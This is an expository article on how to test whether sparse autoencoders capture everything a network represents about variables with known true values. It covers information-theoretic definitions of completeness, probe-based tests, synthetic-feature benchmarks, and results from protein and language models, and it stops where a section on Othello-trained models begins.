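# Testing whether sparse autoencoders are complete, using variables whose true values are known

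## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it would mean for one to be complete

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It represents each internal state as a short list of active units from a pool of thousands or millions. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as a question mark or a catalytic site in a protein. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks represent and compute, use SAEs to inspect models, edit their behaviour and look for signs of misuse or deception.

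People who read a model this way usually assume that everything the model represents will appear in the list. For most properties, they can't check this because nobody has an independent catalogue of what a large network represents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reporting in 2025 on SAE work at Google DeepMind, said it was so unclear how well SAEs work because this ground truth was missing. Experimenters can partly get around the problem by choosing a quantity whose true value they know for every input, such as the piece on a given chess square, the first letter of a word, or a direction planted in artificial data. They can then test whether the SAE's units carry everything about this ground-truth variable that the network's own state carries. An SAE that passes is complete for that variable, though "carry" needs a careful definition.

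### Features as directions, and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every layer holds one vector of numbers for each token. That vector is the activation, written x. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that still serves as a test bed, x has 768 entries. Single entries rarely mean much by themselves. The hypothesis behind SAEs attaches meaning to directions instead, and treats the activation as roughly a sum:

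x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each feature i is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". It has a fixed direction wᵢ and a value fᵢ that measures how strongly the property is present.

A network may represent more features than x has entries, which researchers call superposition. The directions then have to overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up interference from the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each present independently with probability p, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, can read the first feature from h. The reading is wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², and it recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 1%. The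 best linear reading of h recovers exactly half, however rare the features are.

Sparsity, meaning that few features are present at a time, lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. The same toy case shows that how much of a feature we find depends on the method we use to read it from the network.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo the packing. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

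z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix W, adds a learned offset b, and applies a nonlinearity σ to produce z, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry of z is a latent, which fires when its value is above zero. Each latent has a direction, and the decoder produces the reconstruction x̂ by adding up the directions of the firing latents, each scaled by its latent's value. These directions are the columns of D, the dictionary. The residual error, or "dark matter", is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, e = x − x̂.

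There are far more latents than entries in x. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Their baseline loss, which training minimises over many activations, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, and λ controls how strongly that sum is penalized. Training uses no labels. Researchers describe the result by its L0, the average number of latents active per token, and its explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that x̂ reproduces.

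Five designs recur in the experiments:

- ReLU SAEs use the loss above. The penalty also shrinks the values of the latents that do fire.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the k largest latents on each token, so that k fixes L0 directly.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the budget to a whole batch of tokens, which lets some tokens use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, pass values above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active latents.
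- Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct x alone, so that the early latents stay general.

None of these designs has a loss term for finding the network's features, so a low loss is little guarantee that the SAE has found them. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by giving every activation its own latent, and would be useless. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a milder case on artificial data, in which a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 planted features.

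*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have the same L0 and exactly the same reconstruction error while preserving different variables. In its two-dimensional example, one SAE distorts the first coordinate and the other distorts the second by the same amount. Both have the same squared error, but anyone who cares about the first coordinate would want the second SAE. Deshpande also added a loss term to build this preference into training. On GPT-2 small, it reduced the distortion of linear readings by 10.6 to 11.4% across three paired runs without worsening reconstruction error.

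Two training runs on the same data can also give different results. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even with a fixed dictionary, two encoders can be equally accurate at reconstruction but activate different latents on the same input. Completeness is therefore a property of one trained SAE at one layer, and a result from one training run is only weak evidence about the next.

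### Completeness as a sum of information

Call the ground-truth variable V. The mutual information I(V; x) is the number of bits by which knowing x reduces uncertainty about V. The encoder computes z from x and from nothing else, so the pair (x, z) holds no more information than x alone. The chain rule of information theory then gives

I(V; x) = I(V; z) + I(V; x | z)

The left side is the information the activation carries about V. The first term on the right is the information the latents carry about V. The last term is the information about V that the full activation adds when every latent is already known, which is the information the latents lose. An SAE is complete for V when that term is zero.

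There is a second way to write the loss. Anyone who knows z can compute x̂, and anyone who knows x̂ can turn the residual e into x by addition. Given z, then, e and x are interchangeable:

I(V; x | z) = I(V; e | z)

The latents lose precisely what the residual would add to them. That is a different quantity from what the residual carries taken alone.

For example, suppose V is a binary variable that equals 1 on half of all inputs, and x determines V, so I(V; x) = 1 bit. Suppose also that one latent fires on 80% of inputs where V = 1 and never when V = 0, and that no other latent is related to V.

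The latent fires on 40% of inputs, and V is always 1 when it does. The other 60% are all the V = 0 cases (50% of inputs) and the missed V = 1 cases (10%). When the latent doesn't fire, the chance that V = 1 is therefore one in six, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about V. Averaged over all inputs, the remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the latent captures 0.61 of the 1 bit.

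The same latent looks much better as a classifier. Guessing that V = 1 when it fires and V = 0 when it does not is right 90% of the time. Its F1 score, the usual combination of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found), is 0.89. But random guessing would already be right 50% of the time, and accuracy gives equal weight to guesses based on firing and guesses based on silence, although only firing settles the value of V. For a reader who wants to conclude from silence that V is absent, the relevant figure is the one-in-six chance that V is present when the latent is silent.

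An inactive latent also doesn't show that the SAE as a whole has lost the information. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution against this inference in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, because a concept can be spread over several latents (feature splitting) or a narrower latent can fire in place of a broader one on some inputs (feature absorption). If a second latent fired on exactly the 20% that the first missed, the two together would carry the full bit, but the first would still score 0.61.

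### Why the tests use probes

Nobody can compute these quantities for real activations. Mutual information is very hard to estimate when x has hundreds of dimensions, and it would be the wrong quantity anyway because it ignores limits on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message carries all the Shannon information in the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns nothing from it.

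Their remedy is to fix in advance a family F of allowed predictors and to count only what those predictors can extract. Let H_F(V | x) be the lowest average log-loss that any member of F achieves when it predicts V from x, and let H_F(V) be the lowest that it achieves with no input. The usable information is the difference:

I_F(x → V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V | x)

If F contains every possible function, this quantity is mutual information again. If F contains only linear models with Gaussian errors, the quantity reduces to the share of variance explained by a regression.

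In practice, experimenters estimate how much information a vector carries about V by training a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns from labeled examples to predict V from the vector and is then scored on fresh examples. In the one-bit example, a logistic probe on the latent would approach a log-loss of 0.39 bits and so recover the 0.61 bits of information that the latent carries about V.

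Every completeness result depends on the choice of F. The latents z can never have more mutual information with a variable than x does, but they can have more usable information, because computation can make a variable easier to read. In the example of two features packed into one number, a linear probe on h explains half of the variance of the first feature, while a linear probe on a latent that computes ReLU(h) explains nearly all of it. The identity above is therefore only a guide, and the measured "loss" from x to z can be negative. A negative loss means the SAE has done some unpacking that the linear probe could not do.

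The number of latents a probe can use matters as much as the probe's form. A probe over thousands of latents can predict V by combining latents that are each weakly correlated with it, even if a person wouldn't recognise any of them as V. If we instead search thousands of latents for the single best match, the best one will match a rare label fairly well by chance, so it needs to be scored on data that wasn't used to choose it.

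### Five tests

Under the strictest reading of completeness, each variable must be recoverable from a single latent. Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitted a one-variable logistic probe to every latent, and recorded the lowest loss for each task. They used each latent's value before the TopK step, which sets most latents to zero. That earlier value is a linear function of x, so a good score shows that some encoder direction lines up with the concept, but not that the latent fires when it should.

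A looser test lets the probe read a few latents, typically between 2 and 50. If the probe needs five latents to read V, the SAE has split V across them, but a person could still follow how the probe reads it. When the probe can use all the latents, the test checks only whether V can be read linearly from the sparse code, so the SAE can pass even if no single latent means V.

These readings can give very different results for the same SAE. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies Boltz-1, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Standard software can label every residue (a link in the protein chain) as helix, strand or coil. On activations from the part of Boltz-1 that processes the sequence, a linear probe reached an F1 of 0.85 for helix and 0.82 for strand, while the best single latent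 reached 0.73 and 0.51. A probe on all 2,048 latents recovered about 97% of the activation probe's score. So this SAE is nearly complete for a reader who has labels and can train a probe on all the latents, but badly incomplete for one who looks for a single strand latent. In the module that generates atomic coordinates, the probe on all latents recovered only about 82%.

The gap between a probe and individual latents can be wider. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a model of neutrino detector data predicts the model's angular error with an AUROC of 0.925. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) No individual latent passed the validation criteria for the same quantity. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained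 on the label and the latents were not. But a person who browses latents without labels also lacks that advantage.

The fourth test trains a probe on the reconstruction x̂. Apart from fitting noise, a linear probe can't do better on this test than on the all-latents test. Since x̂ = Dz + c, every linear probe on x̂ is also a linear probe on the latents z, but many linear probes on z have no equivalent on x̂. A variable can be harder to read from the reconstruction than from the latents because the decoder maps thousands of latents to a few hundred dimensions, where their directions overlap.

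Smith and colleagues ran most of these tests on one variable, whether a user's prompt to a chat model has harmful intent. A linear probe on the activation was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. The best single latent could not fit the training examples. Around 20 latents could, but they did worse on the unfamiliar set. A probe on the reconstruction scored only 0.0018 below the activation probe on ordinary test data, but 0.048 below it on the unfamiliar set. The reconstruction would have looked complete if they had tested only on familiar data. Harmful intent is a matter of judgement, so its true value is less clear-cut than the contents of a chess square, and this may explain part of the shortfall of the probes on one or 20 latents.

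These four tests all concern prediction. The fifth asks whether editing a latent changes what the network does. An experimenter changes z to z′ and watches the output. The natural-seeming method, to replace x with the new reconstruction, also deletes the residual, so any change in behaviour mixes the edit with the SAE's own error. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the form that avoids this:

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

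Only the edited latents move, and the residual stays in place.

A direction that predicts a variable well may have no causal effect on it, and the reverse can also happen. In Boltz-1, Jedryszek and colleagues found a direction that identified strand residues with an F1 of 0.78 on proteins it was not fitted to, yet adding it to the activation changed the share of strand in the predicted structure by −0.001. They suspect that the network handles strands in a separate store of information about pairs of residues, which their edit did not touch. For coil, adding the probe's direction changed the structure, but adding the best latent's direction did not. A successful edit is also ambiguous, because it can push the network through a pathway that it does not normally use. The causal test is therefore evidence about whether editing a latent can change V, but it does not measure how much information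 about V the latents hold.

A related check replaces x with x̂ and runs the rest of the network on it. The network is frozen, so it cannot adapt to distortions in x̂, whereas a probe is refitted to x̂. Deshpande's SAEs preserved more information for refitted probes than ordinary SAEs did, but they did worse when the frozen GPT-2 used the reconstruction to identify the indirect object of a sentence.

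### Probing the activation, the latents, the reconstruction and the residual

A fuller design trains the same kind of probe on x, z, x̂ and e. The probe on e does not directly measure what the SAE has lost, as the one-bit example shows. Suppose V enters x along a single direction of its own, the latent's dictionary direction matches it, and the SAE rebuilds everything else perfectly. The first SAE in the table has the latent from before, which does not fire on 20% of the V = 1 cases. The second has a latent that fires on every V = 1 case but at 80% of the right strength, the kind of shrinkage that a ReLU SAE's penalty produces.

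| Information about V, in bits (best accuracy) | Latent misses 20% of V = 1 cases | Latent always fires, but too weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| Latents z | 0.61 (90%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| Reconstruction x̂ | 0.61 (90%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| Residual e, alone | 0.11 (60%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| Residual e, beyond what z carries | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The weak latent leaves a fifth of V's direction in the residual whenever V = 1. A probe on the residual therefore predicts V perfectly, even though the latents have lost no information about V. With the latent that misses cases, the residual probe is only 60% accurate, not far above chance, yet the latents have lost 0.39 bits of information about V, all of which the residual would supply. Used alone, the residual probe would overstate the first SAE's loss and understate the second's.

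Real residuals overlap with what the SAE has captured. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that, in the language model Gemma 2 9B, the SAE's output explained half the variance of the residual's nonlinear part. That part is, by construction, partly a function of the SAE's output.

Measuring the quantity in the bottom row requires a different experiment. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *Conditional probing* to measure how much a language model's deeper layers add to its initial word vectors. They train one probe on the baseline and the new representation side by side, train a second on the baseline with zeros in place of the new representation, and subtract the second score from the first. With the word vectors as the baseline, they found that only the part-of-speech information already present in those vectors fades through the layers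 of the model RoBERTa, whereas ordinary probes had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in general. For an SAE, the baseline is z and the addition is e, and the difference between the two scores estimates I(V; e | z) to the extent that probes of that kind can extract it.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 conference paper, trained separate detectors on the reconstruction x̂ and the residual e to tell whether a document had been part of a model's fine-tuning data. The detector trained on e did better in all ten combinations of model and SAE, and neither document length nor word counts explained the result. This is good evidence that a privacy method that edits only latents can leave traces of the fine-tuning data in place. It doesn't show how much information the latents z lack, because z may contain more than a detector can extract from x̂, and z and e may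 contain some of the same evidence.

These comparisons are informative only if the probe on x succeeds. If it fails, a low score on the latents may only mean that the network never represented the variable, or that it represents the variable in a form the probe cannot decode, as with the two features packed into one number. Bad labels can also lower the score. Jedryszek and colleagues' helix probe had an F1 of 0.41 when scored against a database that annotates only the protein regions studied in experiments, and 0.85 when scored against complete labels on the same activations. Nine in ten of its apparent false positives were real helices that the database did not annotate.

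## Artificial activations built from known features

Experimenters can eliminate bad labels and doubts about what the network represents by constructing activations with a program, called a generator, instead of taking them from a network. Each activation the generator produces is exactly a sum of features, which is only a hypothesis for activations in a real network.

The experimenter fixes the N feature directions wᵢ once, usually as random vectors of length 1. For each activation x, the generator picks at random which features are present, draws a positive value fᵢ for each of them, sets the other values to zero and adds up the products fᵢwᵢ. Millions of repetitions produce enough data to train an SAE, which receives only the vectors x.

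The experimenter then compares the SAE's dictionary with the true directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Since the generator also records every fᵢ, the experimenter can separately check whether a latent fires when its feature is present, and an SAE can do well on one check but badly on the other.

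### The 2022 experiment

Researchers at the company Conjecture ran an early version of this test in 2022. They drew 512 feature directions in 256 dimensions. About five features were present at a time, and some features were more common than others. They trained a ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty, then calculated the cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest latent. The average of these values is called the mean max cosine similarity.

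The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely when the penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary did nearly as well. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE still reconstructed the data accurately but learned the wrong directions, so low reconstruction error was not evidence that it had found the true ones.

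They then tried a real language model with 31 million parameters. With no true directions to check against, they compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same activations. If two dictionaries both found the real features, they should agree. The dictionaries agreed on the artificial data, but on the language model their average cosine similarity never rose above about 0.4. Readers pointed out that the artificial data's ratio of two features per dimension was very favourable.

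### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* raised the ratio of features to dimensions to 32, a common ratio of latents to dimensions in SAEs for language models. It built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features present on average and values scattered around 1. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number present. A wrong L0 causes errors of its own, but it can't explain these results because the target was correct.

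In the first setting, every feature appeared equally often, in 0.625% of activations. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK recovered only 3 features, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three designs explained roughly 67% of the variance. The TopK SAE, trained on the same data, recovered 99.9% of the features.

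In the second setting, the rates ranged from about one activation in 16 for the most common features to about one in 300,000 for the rarest. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka SAEs found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

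A feature adds to the squared error only when it is present, so the loss favors this pattern. With rates spread in this way, the most frequent 8% of features account for a little over half of all appearances, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that captured only that 43% would have only slightly higher error, but it would be no use to someone looking for one of the rare features it missed.

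The success of TopK in the first setting is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to the strict limit on active latents, which gives training fewer other ways to reconstruct the data, but doesn't test this explanation. On real activations, SAEs with some weights held at random values scored close to fully trained TopK SAEs. The paper therefore treats TopK's advantage as a product of the simplified data.

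Even the 99.9% figure covers only directions. Suppose the dictionary is perfect, each present feature has the value 1, and each latent reads the activation along its own feature's direction. A present feature contributes 1 to its latent's reading. The other present features lie at random angles and together add noise with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. The latents for the 3,180 absent features are subject to the same noise, and about 40 of them will read above 1 by chance. If the SAE keeps the 20 highest readings, only about 7 will belong to features that are present.

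This is a rough calculation, and the paper does not report how often the latents fired correctly. But a dictionary can clearly be nearly perfect while its latents are wrong most of the time.

### SynthSAEBench: hierarchy and correlation

A language model's features are unlikely to be independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger generator in which some features depend on others. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time.

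For each activation, the generator draws one number per feature from a bell curve, with some correlation among the numbers, and switches on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The threshold determines how common the feature is, from 40% of activations down to 0.05%. About two thirds of the features are also arranged in trees. A child feature can appear only when its parent does, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog, and two children of the same parent never appear together.

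The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at several values of L0, with five runs for each, and scored each latent on how well it detected the feature closest to it in direction. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974.

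Linear probes can therefore extract information from the activations that single latents partly miss. But the two averages cover different features. The probes' average covers the 4,096 most frequent features, while the SAE's is taken over latents. At least 12,288 features had no latent of their own, and these don't lower the SAE's average, so 0.88 is too optimistic for an auditor looking for a particular variable.

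Raising L0 made the latents catch more of their features' appearances but also fire more often when those features were absent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the feature values vary more, every design matched the true directions better but detected the features worse. Weak appearances of a feature became hard to tell from the interference of other features.

Their most surprising finding was that Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of the five designs but had latents that were poor detectors. These SAEs replace the usual encoder with a search that selects the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains until it has made k selections.

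To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. The feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even though their match with the true directions and their F1 both got worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs probably reconstructed better because more overlap creates more accidental ways to build the same vector, and a step-by-step search is good at finding them.

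### What counts as a match

Suppose there are 100 features in 100 dimensions, and an SAE has 50 latents, each an exact copy of a different feature. Counting the features that have a close latent gives a recovery rate of 50%. The mean max cosine similarity is about 0.6, because each missing feature still has a cosine of about 0.2 with some latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main direction score is an average over one-to-one pairs of latents and features. This score is 1.00, because there are only 50 pairs and all of them match perfectly.

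Experiments in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used still other thresholds.

| Experiment | Features and dimensions | Latents | Rule for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 in 256 | 512 or more | Cosine with nearest latent, averaged over features |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 in 100 | 3,200 | Cosine with nearest latent above 0.8 |
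| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 in 768 | 4,096 | One-to-one pairs, cosine averaged over pairs, sign ignored |
| Chen and colleagues | 256 in 48 | 2,048 | Cosine with nearest latent above 0.946, sign ignored |
| Bal | 22 in 8 | 128 | Cosine with nearest latent at least 0.90, sign ignored |

The same cosine threshold is easier to pass by chance in fewer dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a random direction practically never has a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature. In Bal's 8 dimensions, a dictionary of 128 random directions would match about 11% of features at the 0.90 threshold.

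Two studies ranked SAE designs differently on the same kind of data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also trained its four designs on data from SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, TopK matched the true directions best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64, and Matryoshka worst, with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not train a TopK SAE, had found Matryoshka best. They used a different score, and they had also modified the Matryoshka training loss so that fewer latents stopped activating. I would hesitate to choose a design based on either ranking.

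### Features that the best solution loses

Some failures are caused by the loss itself, so better training cannot prevent them. The simplest example comes from the sparsity penalty. If a single latent with value z is used to reconstruct the number 2, the loss (2 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 1.5, which is 25% too small. Bal measured this effect by keeping the same latents active and re-fitting only their values. The values rose by 22.5% on average in a ReLU SAE and barely changed in a TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty.

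In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that features can shrink even when the loss has no penalty term. They analyse an SAE that has no offsets and uses the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. The overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as they do in some small trained networks. They prove that the loss is then at its minimum when each latent takes the direction of one feature. The latents can have the wrong values even though this dictionary is perfect.

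In the first example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension. The second and third point in opposite directions along the other dimension, so they mostly cancel. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is actually the strongest, therefore looks weaker than the first, and the third doesn't appear at all.

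The latents fail to recover the features, but they aren't incomplete. They reconstruct the activation exactly, so they contain all the information in it. The values 1.0 and 0.8 can't be recovered from the activation itself, since any two values that differ by 0.2 would have produced the same activation.

In the second example, the SAE really is incomplete. Three features point 120° apart in a plane and have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives an activation of about (0.17, 0.3). The latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is (0, 0.3). The missing 0.17 came from the difference between the second and third features' values, so the latents have lost information that the activation held.

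Both problems disappear when features are so rare that almost no activation contains two of them. Cui and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers every feature exactly in this limit. For less sparse data, they suggest giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that more features share, and they report that this makes the latents more interpretable. The generators described above put about 5, 20 and 34 features into each activation, so none is near the limit in the proof.

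### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

An SAE's encoder is a single matrix multiplication followed by a threshold. With the dictionary D fixed, one could instead search for the best sparse code for each activation separately, by finding the z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Solvers such as FISTA do this in many small steps, each reducing the error a little and setting small entries to zero. An encoder approximates that search quickly, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

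In theory the gap could be large. A linear reading that works for every combination of features needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number present, as Shi and colleagues explain in their survey, while for a sparse search the growth is close to linear. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give an example with a million features, 100 of them present at a time. The search needs about 920 dimensions and the linear reading about 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096. (An SAE's encoder adds a threshold to the linear reading, so the larger figure doesn't strictly apply to it.)

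Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that simple encoders are not the reason SAEs fail. They generated activations from between 50 and 10,000 features and kept certain combinations of features out of the training data. They then tested whether a probe on the codes could tell if one chosen feature was above 0.5 in these new combinations. When FISTA computed the codes using the true directions, the probe was right about 97% of the time for every number of features, so the activations did contain the necessary information.

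Next they kept the trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery barely improved, whether or not FISTA started from the SAE's own code. Many of the dictionary's directions were wrong, so no search using that dictionary could find the right code.

More training data did not help the SAEs, but it helped a classical method that alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary. With 100 features, the classical method's average correlation with the true values rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples. With 10,000 features, the correlation was about 0.3, so the classical method does not solve the problem of learning a large dictionary either.

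The Matching Pursuit result fits this diagnosis. Those SAEs have a stronger search than ordinary ones, which improved their reconstruction even though the directions they learned were worse. The encoder becomes the main limit only once the dictionary is good, as in the TopK SAE that found 99.9% of the directions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that, as a rule of thumb, recovery becomes feasible at about 2k ln(N/k) dimensions when k of N features are present. For 20 features out of 3,200, that is about 200 dimensions, twice as many as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used. The comparison is loose because the feature values in the two experiments have different distributions. Still, some of the activations in *Sanity Checks* may have contained too many features for any practical method to decode, and that part of the failure shouldn't count against SAEs.

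### When recovery is provable

Chen and colleagues prove that one training method finds every feature. The method adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent fires at a chosen rate. The proof needs several conditions:

- Each activation contains only a few features, and this number does not grow with the total number of features n.
- Any two features rarely appear together. Among the activations that contain one of them, the share that also contain the other must be well below 1/√n.
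- All features appear about equally often, and their values are not too small.
- The true directions are random, and therefore nearly at right angles to one another.
- The SAE has many more latents than there are features, and the offsets lie within a certain range.

Under these conditions, each feature ends up with at least one latent that points almost exactly along it. The proof covers a simplified version of the method in which the offsets are fixed and each latent learns independently. It also requires a very wide SAE. For 256 features, with three active at a time at equal strength, the width condition requires about a million latents, though 2,048 were enough in simulations of that size.

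The condition on features appearing together also seems to matter in practice. In the simulations with 256 features, 1/√n is about 6%, and recovery dropped sharply as the overlap between features approached 6%.

Not all the other generators meet these conditions. In the equal-rate setting of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a feature accompanies any other about 0.6% of the time, below the limit of 1.8% for 3,200 features. In the uneven setting, the most common features accompany every other feature about 6% of the time, and feature rates differ by a factor of 20,000, so this setting fails two conditions. SynthSAEBench also exceeds the co-occurrence limit, since a parent feature accompanies its child 100% of the time.

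The guarantee therefore stops applying at roughly the point where the data become realistic. It also does not extend to other training methods. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of 3,200 features on data with equal rates and little overlap.

### Matched latents that never fire

A latent can point in exactly the right direction and still be useless for detecting its feature. Bal showed this with a small network trained to compress 32 features into 8 numbers and then reconstruct them. After training, the network represented 22 features well and dropped the other 10. The network learned the directions itself, but the experimenter still controlled the features.

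Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the 8-number activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately degraded one with k = 13. For each of the 22 features, he picked the latent with the closest direction and gave the network inputs that contained only that feature. He then set the latent to zero, measured how much the network's output for the feature dropped, and compared that drop with the average change in the other outputs.

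For the good SAE, the typical drop was about 169 times the change elsewhere, so most matched latents had the effect their directions suggested. But for 2 of the 22 features, the matched latent never fired in 500 inputs, so setting it to zero changed nothing, even though its cosine with the feature was above 0.9999. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired.

The figure of 17 is less alarming than it looks because most of these features must have been poorly matched from the start, and it isn't surprising for a poorly matched latent to stay silent. Bal's abstract describes all 17 as having passed the 0.90 test, but the body of the paper identifies only one that did, with a cosine of 0.92. By that test, the degraded SAE recovered only 11% of the features, the rate expected from random directions.

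A rerun with fully repeatable arithmetic gives a better comparison. The good SAE again had 2 silent latents among 22 matches. The new k = 13 SAE was much less degraded. In that SAE, 18 features passed the test, and 3 of their latents were silent, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9995.

The two failures in the good SAE happened because the network had stored some features in pairs, along the same line but in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE learned one latent for the line, and since a latent can't be negative, it fired every time for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Bal's rule ignored the sign of the cosine, so it matched the latent to both features. A rule that included the sign would have rejected the match with feature 8.

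The same latent could still steer the network. Forcing it to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, raised the output for the silent feature and changed little else. Bal found this in five opposite pairs. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the latent would reveal the feature during ordinary use.

Bal tested only the closest latent for each feature, so another latent may have carried the information that the closest one missed. He also applied the test to a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Of 83 concepts, 7 had a matching latent, and 1 of those 7 never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

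### What a generator cannot show about a trained network

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their generator as a minimum test. Its activations are sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the generator is easier than a language model in every respect, and it may not be. The generator's directions are random, so they don't depend on which features appear together, whereas a trained network could learn to give such features more separate directions. A generator can also be more crowded with features than any real layer.

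It is unclear which generator settings would match a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that directions in their generator overlap about as much as a billion features would in a layer the size of Gemma 2 2B's. That seems demanding enough, but nobody knows whether Gemma has a million features or a billion. They acknowledge that the right correlation strengths and hierarchy shape are also unknown.

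Some evidence suggests that the generator resembles real models in important ways. It reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs for language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs learning good latents despite poor reconstruction, and labelled probes outperforming single latents. This is encouraging, but the patterns were known in advance and may have other causes in a real network. The 2022 experiment also gives reason for caution, because dictionaries that matched each other on artificial data did not match on a language model.

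If a network stores a variable along a curve or across several dimensions, a generator built from single directions can't show how an SAE would handle it. Most generators also compute nothing further from x, whereas a language model uses its activations to compute its output. Some errors in x will change that output and others won't, but an experiment that ends with the activation can't distinguish between these errors.

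## The state of the board in models trained on Othello and chess

Models trained on transcripts of board games avoid several of these problems. They learn their own feature directions and use their activations to predict moves, but a short program can still compute the contents of every square from the transcript.

### A trained network with a computable truth

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change distant squares, and working out the current board from a list of moves requires replaying the game.

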